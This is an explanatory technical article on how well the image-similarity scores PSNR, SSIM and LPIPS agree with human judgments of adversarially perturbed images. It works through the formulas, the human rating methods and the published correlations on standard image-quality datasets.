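# Do PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS match human judgments of adversarially perturbed images?

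## The three scores and how they are checked against people

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure how closely an altered image resembles its original. All three are full-reference metrics, which means that computing them requires both images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images. Similar images have a high PSNR and SSIM but a low LPIPS. Engineers use the scores mostly on ordinary distortions such as blur, compression artefacts and sensor noise.

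Researchers also use these scores on adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image computed to make a machine-learning model err, usually in the hope that no person will notice them. Papers that propose such attacks often cite a score as evidence that people won't notice the change. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, attack photographs with tiny image filters and call the changes "hardly noticeable" because PSNR stays above 20. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports an SSIM of about 0.96 for both variants of its attack, with an LPIPS of about 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other, and rates the variant with the lower LPIPS as reasonably imperceptible. A score is good evidence of whether people would notice a change only if someone has compared it with what people report when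 they look at attacked images.

### Perturbations and their size

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of the model's loss, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the model's error fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel value up or down by the same small amount according to the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, adjusts the image to keep the total change within a fixed limit.

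That limit is usually a pixel norm. A colour image $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high holds $N = 3wh$ numbers, one per colour channel per pixel. Write $\delta_i$ for the change to the $i$-th number. Then

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of nonzero } \delta_i, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

L0 counts the changed values (some authors count changed pixels instead), L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L∞ is the largest single change. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attack may make by the chosen measure. A common L∞ budget is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

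Such a budget is based on the assumption that people won't notice any change within it. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured perturbations by pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed a good match with human perception without giving evidence. But people may notice a change that is within the budget, or miss one that exceeds it.

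### PSNR

PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

The 255 is the largest value a channel can take in an 8-bit image, and taking the logarithm and multiplying by 10 converts the ratio to decibels (dB). Two identical images have an MSE of zero and so an infinite PSNR. Software that stores pixel values between 0 and 1 uses 1 instead of 255 and gets the same result.

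If an attack moves every channel of every pixel up or down by exactly 8 levels, each squared change is 64, so the MSE is 64 and PSNR is $10\log_{10}(65025/64)$, or 30.1 dB. The result doesn't depend on which values went up and which went down, so random speckle, a fine checkerboard and a uniform brightening of the whole picture all score 30.1 dB. A change that leaves 63 of every 64 values untouched and moves the remaining one by 64 levels also scores 30.1 dB.

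The example is close to real practice, because FGSM at ε = 8 changes every value by ±8. Apart from the effect of pixels that hit the ends of the brightness scale or have a gradient of exactly zero, its PSNR is 30.1 dB on every photograph, so reporting it only restates the budget. For other attacks that change no value by more than ε, the MSE is at most ε², so PSNR is at least $20\log_{10}(255/\varepsilon)$, which is 36.1 dB for a budget of 4, 30.1 for 8 and 24.0 for 16. The 20 dB threshold that Warnecke and Rieck use is much looser than any of these, since it corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 25.5 levels, a tenth of the scale.

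PSNR is also L2 in other units. Since the sum of squared changes is $N$ times the MSE,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{255\sqrt{N}}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

For images of one size, $N$ is constant, so PSNR falls whenever L2 rises, and the two rank any set of perturbations in exactly opposite order. For a single image at a fixed size, L2 therefore adds no information to PSNR, although *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of attacks on medical imaging models, lists both among five "complementary" metrics. Averages over a test set can still disagree slightly, because averaging decibels is not the same as averaging lengths. The same L2 gives a higher PSNR on a larger image. An L2 of 3,104 gives 30.1 dB on a 224 × 224 colour image (the ±8 case) and 32.6 dB on a 299 × 299 image.

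### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) proposed SSIM in *Image Quality Assessment* because PSNR is insensitive to the pattern of an error. They damaged a photograph of a boat in five ways, tuning each to an MSE of about 210, which is a PSNR of 24.9 dB. The five versions differ greatly in how good they look, and their SSIM scores differ too: 0.99 for a uniform brightness shift, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white dots, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression. They argued that human vision is adapted to extracting the structure of a scene, so a score should penalise lost structure more than a shift in overall brightness or contrast.

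The computation runs in a small window that slides across both images, in the original version 11 × 11 pixels with more weight at the centre. For one window position,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = L \times S, \qquad \text{luminance } L = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_y\mu_x}{C_1+\mu_y^2+\mu_x^2}, \qquad \text{contrast and structure } S = \frac{C_2+2\sigma_{xy}}{C_2+\sigma_y^2+\sigma_x^2}.$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the mean brightness of the original and altered patches, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations (how much brightness varies inside each patch), and $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance (how much their brightness varies together). The constants $C_1 = (0.01 \times 255)^2 \approx 6.5$ and $C_2 = (0.03 \times 255)^2 \approx 58.5$ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are near zero. Wang and colleagues defined contrast and structure as separate factors, which merge into the second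 fraction under the usual choice of constants. The SSIM of an image is the average of this value over all window positions.

Suppose we add noise of ±8 levels to a greyscale image, with random signs unrelated to the picture. The noise has a variance of 64 and a mean of about zero, so the luminance term stays near 1 and the score depends almost entirely on the second fraction.

On a perfectly flat patch, such as clear sky, the original variance and the covariance are both zero, so the fraction is $58.5 / (64 + 58.5)$, or about 0.48. On a textured patch with a standard deviation of 40, such as foliage, the original variance is 1,600, the altered variance 1,664 and the covariance 1,600, so the fraction is $(3200 + 58.5)/(3264 + 58.5)$, or about 0.98. PSNR is 30.1 dB in both places. Under the same attack, a picture that is half sky and half foliage would average about 0.73 and one that is all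 foliage about 0.98, so an average SSIM depends on the photographs in the test set as well as on the attack.

A little algebra shows where the gap comes from. One minus the contrast-structure term equals

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2-2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2},$$

and the numerator is the squared error inside the window once any shift in mean brightness has been taken out. SSIM, then, is largely a local squared error divided by how busy the patch is. The division imitates contrast masking, the tendency of strong texture to hide small changes. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical analysis of the index, stresses the kinship: it cites earlier work in which a version without the constants tracked local MSE with a coefficient of determination between 0.93 and 1. Brightness shifts are the main exception. Raising a mid-grey patch by 8 levels also costs 30.1 dB of PSNR, yet leaves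 SSIM at 0.998.

Masking is a real effect, and SSIM arguably matches human vision better than PSNR in this respect. But Wang and colleagues designed SSIM to predict quality, not visibility, and they pointed out that a distortion may be "clearly visible but not so objectionable". Their contrast-stretched image of a boat has a high SSIM although it visibly differs from the original. A high score is appropriate there if the aim is to judge the quality of a compressed photograph, but it doesn't show that an attacker's changes would go unnoticed.

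*Understanding SSIM* shows that the common rule of treating two images as indistinguishable when their SSIM is 0.99 or more can fail in both directions. A black image and one at level 2 of 255 look the same on most screens but have an SSIM of 0.62. Many programs also convert colour images to grey before computing SSIM, so pairs of plainly different colours with nearly equal grey values score about 0.99. This second failure matters for attacks that recolour images.

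SSIM also has more than one version. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, compared the common software versions and found that they differ in window shape, border rules and how much they shrink images before scoring. They called the result a "bendable ruler". Shrinking has a large effect on fine noise. Wang and colleagues averaged 2 × 2 blocks of pixels before scoring their test images. Doing this to the noise above halves its standard deviation from 8 to 4 and raises the flat patch's SSIM from 0.48 to 0.79, with no change to the attack.

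### LPIPS

LPIPS moves the comparison from pixels to the inside of a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, had noticed that networks trained to classify photographs respond to images in ways that agree fairly well with human judgments of similarity. Their distance between an image $x$ and an altered version $x_0$ is

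$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\|_2^2 .$$

To compute LPIPS, a program first runs both images through the same classifier, such as AlexNet or VGG, two older, well-studied designs. Each chosen layer $l$ turns an image into a grid of $H_l \times W_l$ positions. Each position $(h,w)$ has a list of numbers, called activations, with one for each channel. A channel is a learned pattern detector. One in an early layer may respond to an edge at a certain angle, and one in a later layer may respond to fur.

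The program then normalises the activation vector at each position by dividing it by its length, which gives the unit vectors $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}$. With two channels, activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so doubling every activation adds no distance. Changing the ratio between channels does add distance. For example, (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), and its squared distance from (0.6, 0.8) is 0.08 before weighting.

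The program then multiplies the difference in each channel by a learned weight from the list $w_l$ (the symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication), squares and adds the results, averages over all positions in the layer, and sums over the layers. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) describes LPIPS as a weighted mean squared error between normalised feature maps. PSNR also uses mean squared error, but computes it from pixel values instead of a network's responses.

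Zhang and colleagues fitted the LPIPS weights to human judgments. They showed raters a 64 × 64 pixel patch with two damaged versions of it and asked which version was closer to the original. They then fitted the weights to predict the raters' choices, without changing the underlying network. For VGG, this meant learning 1,472 weights (some later work omits them). The damage included noise, blur, colour shifts, warping, JPEG compression and the artefacts of image-processing networks, but not adversarial perturbations, so using LPIPS on attacked images applies it to a kind of change the raters never judged. The raters also judged only which of two differences was smaller, not whether either was visible.

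An LPIPS value has no unit, and the same pair of images gets a different value from AlexNet than from VGG. The value also depends on how the input is scaled, because scaling changes the network's activations. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) states that it uses AlexNet and rescales pixel values to between -1 and 1. Without this information, a reader cannot safely compare an LPIPS of 0.24 in one paper with the same value in another.

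The three formulas weight the same change differently, so they can rank two attacks in opposite orders. *XSPA* (2026) compares an attack confined to an X-shaped set of pixels with one that picks the most salient pixels. The X-shaped attack does better on SSIM (0.973 against 0.961) and LPIPS (0.065 against 0.086) but worse on PSNR (34.2 dB against 34.6), and the paper calls the evidence "mixed rather than uniformly favorable". *Anti-I2V* (2026) perturbs photographs so that video generators cannot misuse them. Its method ranks last of six on SSIM, fifth on PSNR and third on LPIPS. The paper argues that the method alters colour in ways people notice less and that PSNR and SSIM reflect human vision poorly. That may well be right, but the scores cannot settle it, because the question is which of them match human judgment.

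### Four ways of asking people

Experimenters have put the matter to human observers in at least four ways, and each way asks something different.

The oldest method, from television engineering, uses impairment ratings. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) showed raters each original on the left of a monitor and its attacked version on the right, and told them which was which. The raters chose one of five grades: 5 for imperceptible, 4 for perceptible but not annoying, 3 for slightly annoying, 2 for annoying and 1 for very annoying. The average over raters is the mean opinion score (MOS). It measures how bad the damage looks to someone who can compare the two images directly. Only the border between 5 and 4 separates invisible changes from visible ones, and the average doesn't show how many raters were on each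 side of it. An MOS of 4.5 may mean that half the raters saw the change and half did not, or that most saw nothing while a few found it annoying.

Adjustment to the just noticeable difference (JND) directly measures the point at which people begin to see a change. Sen and colleagues fixed a pattern of change $v$ and let each participant raise or lower its strength $a$ with the arrow keys, so that the screen showed the original plus $a$ times $v$. Participants submitted the image at which they began to see a difference, and they could return to zero to see the original again. The strength they chose shows how much of that pattern an attacker can add before a person notices. The method also provides a strict test for any score, because a score that matches perception should take the same value at the threshold for every pattern.

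In same-or-different trials, the observer cannot adjust the strength of the perturbation and has little time to look. Zhang and colleagues showed two patches for one second each, separated by a blank gap of a quarter of a second, and asked whether they were the same. The share of "different" answers is the perceptibility rate, which estimates how often people notice a given change at a glance. People sometimes answer "different" even when the patches are identical, so the rate would be above zero even for an invisible change. Zhang and colleagues included control pairs for each observer, 32 identical and 8 with heavy noise, and people marked 70.4% of these controls "same". Even if every observer caught all the noisy pairs, about 12% of the identical pairs were marked "different". A perceptibility rate of 12% for an attack could therefore mean that nobody saw the change, and a study can check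 this only if its trials include identical pairs.

Realism ratings measure whether someone who never saw the original would grow suspicious of an image. The observer sees one image and judges whether it looks like an authentic photograph. The method suits unrestricted attacks, such as recolouring objects, which have no pixel-norm limit and rely on the altered image looking natural. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) reported that few papers on such attacks tested their claims on people and that none of those tests gave statistically significant results. Its successor, *SCOOTER* (2025), supplies a standard procedure and more than 30,000 crowd-sourced ratings, and found that people can easily tell unrestricted attacks from authentic images.

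Same-or-different trials and realism ratings can disagree. If an attack cleanly turns a red car blue, every observer in a same-or-different trial will notice, but a realism rater will have no reason to object. With faint speckle over a clear sky, observers might miss the change if the second patch follows quickly, while a realism rater with time to study the sky might object. The relevant test depends on the situation an attack paper addresses. A moderator who checks uploaded pictures doesn't see the originals, whereas someone who posts a protected version of a family portrait knows the original very well. Sen and colleagues list the moderator's situation, where no original is available, as a limitation of their own design.

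### Measuring agreement

Once each image has both a score and a human rating, researchers usually summarise the match by a correlation. Suppose that five attacked images have these (invented) values:

| Image | PSNR (dB) | MOS |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 1.5 |
| B | 28 | 3.5 |
| C | 32 | 4.5 |
| D | 36 | 4.9 |
| E | 48 | 5.0 |

Rank correlation (Spearman's) uses only the order. Number the images from worst to best by PSNR and again by MOS, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of image $i$. With $n$ images and no ties,

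$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The images are in the order A to E in both columns, so every $d_i$ is zero and $\rho$ is 1. If the raters had preferred C to D, with the 4.5 and the 4.9 swapped, two of the differences would be 1 and -1, and $\rho$ would drop to $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

Linear correlation (Pearson's) asks how closely the points follow a straight line. With $x_i$ for the scores, $y_i$ for the ratings and bars for their averages,

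$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

For the raw values in the table, $r$ is 0.79. The scores and ratings put the images in the same order, but the relationship is not linear. From A to B, a gain of 4 dB comes with a rise of two grades, while from D to E, a gain of 12 dB comes with a rise of only a tenth of a grade, because ratings cannot go above 5. Many studies therefore fit an S-shaped curve from score to rating before computing the linear correlation, which generally makes the correlation higher. Fezza and colleagues did this with a five-parameter curve. LPIPS falls as images grow more alike, so if it matches human judgments well, its correlation is near -1 with MOS and near 1 with the perceptibility rate. Many tables omit the sign.

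Neither coefficient shows the score at which a perturbation becomes visible. PSNR orders the images in the table correctly, so a reader can infer that a new attack at 34 dB probably falls between C and D. To estimate whether a person would notice it, the reader would also need to know how many raters chose grade 5 for the images that averaged 4.5 and 4.9, which no correlation preserves.

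## How the scores do on blur, compression and other ordinary distortions

Researchers have often compared PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS with human ratings of ordinary distortions. Four collections of rated images recur in this work.

LIVE has 29 original photographs and 779 damaged versions. *PerSIM* (2018) lists its five types of damage: JPEG compression, JPEG2000 compression, white noise, Gaussian blur and errors from a fading radio channel. CSIQ has 30 originals and six types of damage. *A survey on IQA* (2021) counts 866 images in total and lists the types as the same two kinds of compression, blur, white noise, pink noise (which has more coarse variation than white noise) and reduced contrast.

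TID2013 applies 24 types of distortion, each at five strengths, to only 25 originals, which makes 3,000 distorted images. The types include many kinds of noise, transmission errors, misplaced blocks and altered colours. Observers saw an original with two distorted versions and picked the version that differed less from the original. Each version appeared in nine comparisons per session and earned a point each time it was picked, so its rating runs from 0 to 9. The ratings come from 524,340 comparisons by observers in five countries.

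*PIPAL* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) combines traditional distortions with the output of many programs that enlarge or denoise images. Some of these programs are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real photographs. ("Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to an attack.) The three older sets contain no GAN output. PIPAL has 250 originals, 40 distortion types and 29,000 altered images. Its ratings come from 1.13 million pairwise choices, converted to scores with the Elo system used in chess.

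Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, tabulated rank correlations between the scores and the human ratings on all four:

| Dataset | Originals | Altered images | Types | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 29 | 779 | 5 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.932 |
| CSIQ | 30 | 866 | 6 | 0.810 | 0.865 | 0.903 |
| TID2013 | 25 | 3,000 | 24 | 0.687 | 0.727 | 0.670 |
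| PIPAL | 250 | 29,000 | 40 | 0.255 | 0.340 | 0.843 |

(Liu and colleagues count 886 images in CSIQ and 25,850 in PIPAL.)

SSIM ranks first on LIVE and TID2013, and LPIPS ranks first on CSIQ and PIPAL. Some of these rankings could change depending on which version of each score is used. For LPIPS on TID2013, *(ASNA) An Attention-based Siamese-Difference Neural Network with Surrogate Ranking Loss function* (2021) reports 0.80 with AlexNet and 0.75 with VGG, either of which would move LPIPS from last place to first. The dataset's official page, *TAMPERE IMAGE DATABASE 2013 TID2013, version 1.0*, lists SSIM at 0.637 instead of 0.727, and PSNR at 0.640 when computed on brightness alone and 0.687 in colour.

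The LPIPS figure for PIPAL, 0.843, needs the most caution. Gu and colleagues measured only 0.560 with AlexNet. Liu and colleagues retrained the learned scores on their own dataset of attacked images, but don't state whether they also retrained LPIPS on PIPAL, which would probably explain the gap. Even 0.560 is well above the figures for SSIM and PSNR, so LPIPS seems to have a real advantage on PIPAL. The figures for PSNR and SSIM also fall too much from LIVE to PIPAL for differences between software versions to explain the drop.

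### One type at a time, and all types together

PSNR does worse on TID2013 than on LIVE partly because TID2013's 3,000 images have only roughly five different PSNR values. Ponomarenko, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Image database TID2013*, describe adjusting each distortion until the image reached a PSNR of about 33, 30, 27, 24 or 21 dB. If people find one type of damage much worse than another at 27 dB, PSNR still gives both about the same score.

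A score can then rank images well within each type and badly across types. Suppose that noisy images at 33, 27 and 21 dB get ratings of 6, 5 and 4, and images with misplaced blocks at 32, 26 and 20 dB get 3, 2 and 1 (all invented). The rank correlation is 1 within each type. For the six images together, the squared rank differences add up to 10, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.71.$$

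In TID2013, PSNR and SSIM matched human ratings less closely on larger groups of distortion types. Ponomarenko and colleagues found that brightness-only PSNR had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.913 on three standard types (white noise, blur and JPEG compression), 0.822 on a group of eleven types, mostly noise, and 0.640 on all 24. The correlations for SSIM were 0.837, 0.757 and 0.637.

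PSNR matches human judgments better on some single distortion types than on all types together. TID2008, the predecessor of TID2013, had 17 types at four strengths. *Color image quality assessment measure using multivariate generalized Gaussian distribution* (2014) reports that PSNR reached 0.908 on TID2008's additive Gaussian noise, 0.902 on its high-frequency noise and 0.865 on its blur. Ponomarenko and colleagues report 0.553 for all 17 types together. TID2013 kept both noise types and added a milder level of each.

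Of the ordinary distortions, high-frequency noise probably looks most like the fine speckle of a gradient attack. PSNR ranks different strengths of this noise much as people do, which gives some support for using it to compare one attack at several budgets, but much less for comparing attacks that produce different patterns.

*Full-reference image quality assessment by combining global and local distortion measures* (2014) supports the noise result, finding that PSNR beat most rival scores on seven kinds of noise in TID2008. But every score in that comparison did badly on pattern noise, block-wise damage, brightness shifts and contrast changes, even when each type was evaluated separately. Researchers still report results by distortion type, as *Partial-Reference IQA Based on Hermite-Gauss Structural Prediction and Texture Deviation* (2026) does for TID2013 and PIPAL.

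Two of these failures have simple causes. In TID2013, the five contrast levels alternate between lower and higher contrast. People prefer higher contrast, so their ratings go up and down while PSNR falls steadily. For block-wise damage, the first level has more blocks than the others, but they are fainter. Observers cared more about the total area covered than about how strongly the blocks stood out, so these ratings did not fall steadily either. The block result may matter for attacks that concentrate a large change in a few places.

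TID2013 includes a distortion that changes colour saturation but not the brightness component, so PSNR computed on brightness alone hardly responds to it. On the group of distortions that affect colour, brightness-only PSNR scored 0.539, against 0.734 for colour PSNR. On the noise group, however, brightness-only PSNR did better (0.822 against 0.769). One likely reason is that this group includes noise concentrated in the colour components, which people see less easily than noise in brightness.

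Combining the distortion types in LIVE lowers the correlations only slightly. *PerSIM* lists correlations for SSIM between 0.940 and 0.976 on the five individual types and 0.945 on all of them together. For PSNR, they range from 0.843 to 0.945, with 0.898 overall. A correlation above 0.9 on LIVE is therefore weak evidence that a score can compare unfamiliar kinds of distortion.

Ponomarenko and colleagues also sorted the 3,000 images by human rating and split them into three equal groups. In the worst-looking third, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.538 for PSNR and 0.448 for SSIM. In the best-looking third, they were 0.125 and 0.355. Correlations usually fall when the range of damage narrows, but the researchers also point out that many distortions in the best group were practically invisible, so observers comparing two such images chose at random. Attackers want their images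 to be in this group, where neither score predicts the ratings well.

### When the altered texture looks right

The low figures on PIPAL have a different explanation. When a GAN enlarges a small photograph of grass, it invents blades that look convincing but aren't where the original blades were. PSNR compares each pixel with the pixel at the same position in the original, and SSIM compares small windows in the same way, so the invented texture counts as a large error in both.

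PSNR rankings can differ sharply from human ratings, as they did in Gu and colleagues' comparison of twelve image-enlargement programs. RCAN had the highest PSNR (25.2 dB) but came fifth in the human ratings. ESRGAN, which uses a GAN, came eleventh on PSNR (22.5 dB) but first in both the human ratings and LPIPS. The raters judged how similar each image looked to the original, not whether it looked real.

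Across all the images enlarged by GANs, where the network had generated new texture, LPIPS with AlexNet had the highest rank correlation with human judgments (0.488), followed by SSIM (0.339) and PSNR (0.284). For images enlarged by programs designed to maximise PSNR, where the damage was mainly lost detail, SSIM (0.690) slightly beat LPIPS (0.678), and PSNR was lowest (0.546).

Gu and colleagues attributed much of the remaining error to small misalignments, which people tend to overlook in dense texture. To test this, they changed AlexNet's downsampling steps so that a slight shift in the image would alter the result less. LPIPS's correlation with human ratings on PIPAL rose from 0.560 to 0.592. The gain is modest, so misalignment explains at most part of the error.

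How the scores rank depends on the distortions in each dataset. SSIM works well on the blur, noise and compression in LIVE. TID2013 mixes many different types of distortion at matched PSNR, and PIPAL contains repainted texture, which position-by-position comparison handles badly.

### BAPPS, the dataset behind LPIPS

Zhang and colleagues fitted LPIPS to human judgments from their Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS). BAPPS consists of small image patches and covers far more kinds of distortion than the four datasets above, but it has fewer judgments per example.

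One family of distortions has 20 basic operations, such as noise, blur, shifts and warps, and 308 sequences that apply two of them in turn. A second family comes from 96 neural networks that the team trained briefly on tasks such as denoising and colouring, to collect their typical artefacts. The rest are outputs of real programs for enlarging images, interpolating video frames, deblurring video and colouring photographs.

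In the two-choice task, people took about three seconds on average to pick which of two altered patches was closer to the original. Five people judged each test example. A score gets credit for the share of them who picked the same patch, so if four of the five prefer one patch, a score that picks it gets 80%. People also fall short of 100% because they disagree with each other. In that example, one person's choice would match another's with a probability of $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%. Random guessing gets 50% on average.

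| Distortions | People | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operations | 80.8% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 73.9% |
| Network artefacts | 84.4% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 83.4% |
| Real programs | 69.5% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| All six test sets | 73.9% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 69.8% |

(Zhang and colleagues tested L2, which makes the same choices as PSNR because all patches are the same size.)

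LPIPS closes about 83% of the gap between guessing and human agreement, while PSNR and SSIM each close about 55%. LPIPS has an unfair advantage in the first two rows, because Zhang and colleagues fitted its weights to human judgments of the same families of distortion. But AlexNet without any fitting to these judgments still reached 68.9% overall, so most of the lead comes from the network's responses. PSNR and SSIM do especially badly on the basic operations, probably because these include shifts and warps. Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed for geometric changes.

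The team also ran same-or-different trials on 9,600 altered patches, collecting three answers for each. People marked only 27.9% of these pairs "same". Methods that did well at the two-choice task generally did well here too, with a correlation of 0.928 between the two sets of results.

BAPPS contains no adversarial perturbations. Its noise is random or follows a fixed pattern, and its network artefacts are by-products of image processing. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues later added adversarial perturbations to BAPPS patches in *R-LPIPS* (2023), but aimed them at LPIPS itself.

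### What attacks have that these datasets lack

Many attacks change images much less than the distortions in these datasets do. Ponomarenko and colleagues added TID2013's mildest level, 33 dB, after critics complained that TID2008 lacked nearly invisible distortions. An FGSM attack with a budget of 8 out of 255 has a PSNR of 30.1 dB, so the milder images in TID2013 overlap with common attacks in overall error. But the weakest FGSM setting that Liu and colleagues used, a budget of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, gives about 46 dB, which means a root-mean-square change less than a quarter of that at TID2013's mildest level. Liu and colleagues cite the scarcity of such faint changes as one reason they built their own set of 10,586 attacked images rated for visibility.

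The pattern of an adversarial attack depends on the target model's gradient. Additive Gaussian noise is random and independent of the photograph, whereas FGSM sets the sign of every change according to the photograph and the target model. Attacks on two models can therefore leave different patterns on the same picture, and a pattern may be easier to see if its larger changes fall in smooth areas. Because LPIPS measures changes in a classifier's responses, an attack that strongly disturbs those responses may also raise LPIPS more than the visible change warrants.

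Finally, an attacker searches for the most damaging change within a limit. The distortions in TID2013 were also adjusted, but only to reach a chosen PSNR, not to fool a model. Attacks often use most of the change they are allowed, so attacks with the same L∞ limit can have similar PSNR values, much like different distortions at one level of TID2013. Any difference in how visible they are must then come largely from the pattern of the change and where it falls in the image, which PSNR ignores.

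## A 2019 laboratory study of 360 attacked images

In 2019 Fezza and colleagues published 360 attacked images with human ratings, which they believed to be the first such collection. The correlations with these ratings were 0.958 for PSNR and 0.939 for SSIM, much higher than those for TID2013.

The researchers took twelve pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, choosing ones that varied in colour and fine detail. They cropped each to 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of the classifier they attacked (Inception v3), to avoid distortion from resizing. They then applied six attacks to each picture at five strengths.

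All six attacks, including FGSM and PGD, follow the gradient of the classifier's loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step in smaller increments, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries over part of the direction of its earlier steps. Deepfool looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) searches for a change with a small L2 that produces a confident error.

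The team chose attack strengths to cover the whole rating scale, which meant pushing some attacks far beyond normal use. Deepfool's overshoot setting defaults to 0.02 in the software they used. They set it to values from 0.25 to 500, and Deepfool's changes were still often invisible.

Eighteen untrained observers, who had passed tests of eyesight and colour vision, graded each attacked image beside its original on the five-grade impairment scale, where 5 means the impairment is imperceptible. They sat in a room with grey walls and controlled lighting, about seven picture heights from the monitor. At that distance one degree of the visual field covers about 37 pixels, so someone who leaned in or zoomed in would probably notice more.

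The 360 pairs took three sessions of at most 20 minutes each, which allows at most ten seconds per pair, including about five for the grading screen. The average ratings were spread fairly evenly across the scale, except for an excess between 4.5 and 5 that came mainly from images attacked with Deepfool.

Fezza and colleagues compared the ratings with fifteen full-reference metrics and three pixel norms. These are the results for the three norms and four of the metrics:

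| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation | Typical error (grades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.275 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.357 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 | 0.533 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.942 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 | 0.416 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.613 |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 | 1.12 |

MS-SSIM is SSIM computed at several image sizes. MAD (most apparent distortion) uses one method for faint damage and another for obvious damage. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between predicted and actual ratings. SSIM's typical error is too small to fit its linear correlation. Judging from the other rows, it should be about 0.46, so one of SSIM's two figures is probably wrong. The study did not test LPIPS, which had appeared the year before.

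### The curve behind the linear correlations

Before computing a linear correlation, Fezza and colleagues converted each score $x$ into a predicted rating with the curve

$$Q(x)=\beta_1\left(\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_2(x-\beta_3)}}\right)+\beta_4x+\beta_5.$$

The first term is S-shaped. Its height depends on $\beta_1$, its steepness on $\beta_2$ and its midpoint on $\beta_3$. The other two terms add a straight line. For each metric, a program searched for the five values that brought the predictions closest to the ratings. The linear correlation then measures how closely these predictions follow the ratings.

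The S-shaped curve allows for ratings that level off at both ends of the scale, but the correlation measures how well a score predicts ratings after the curve has been fitted to those same ratings. The study does not list the fitted values, so a researcher who reports a PSNR of 35 dB for a new attack cannot use the curve to convert that score into a predicted rating.

The curve also explains why PSNR has a higher linear correlation than L2 (0.962 against 0.914) although their rank correlations are the same. All the images are the same size, so PSNR and L2 carry the same information in different units. PSNR is logarithmic, so doubling a perturbation always lowers PSNR by 6 dB, whether the change grows from 1 brightness level to 2 or from 32 to 64. On the L2 scale, weak perturbations are bunched near zero and strong ones are far apart, so an S-curve fits them less well. Taking the logarithm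 of L2 before fitting should give the same 0.962 as PSNR.

### Whether the results count against pixel norms

Fezza and colleagues concluded that pixel norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible a perturbation is and that the fifteen metrics are a "solid alternative". They credited the metrics' success to the features of human vision built into them.

The study's table only partly supports this. By rank correlation, MAD is the only one of the fifteen metrics that beats L2. PSNR ties with L2, and the other thirteen, including SSIM, do worse. Even by linear correlation, where its units put it at a disadvantage, L2 beats seven of the fifteen. PSNR comes second on both measures but does not model human vision, so the proposed explanation does not fit one of the best results.

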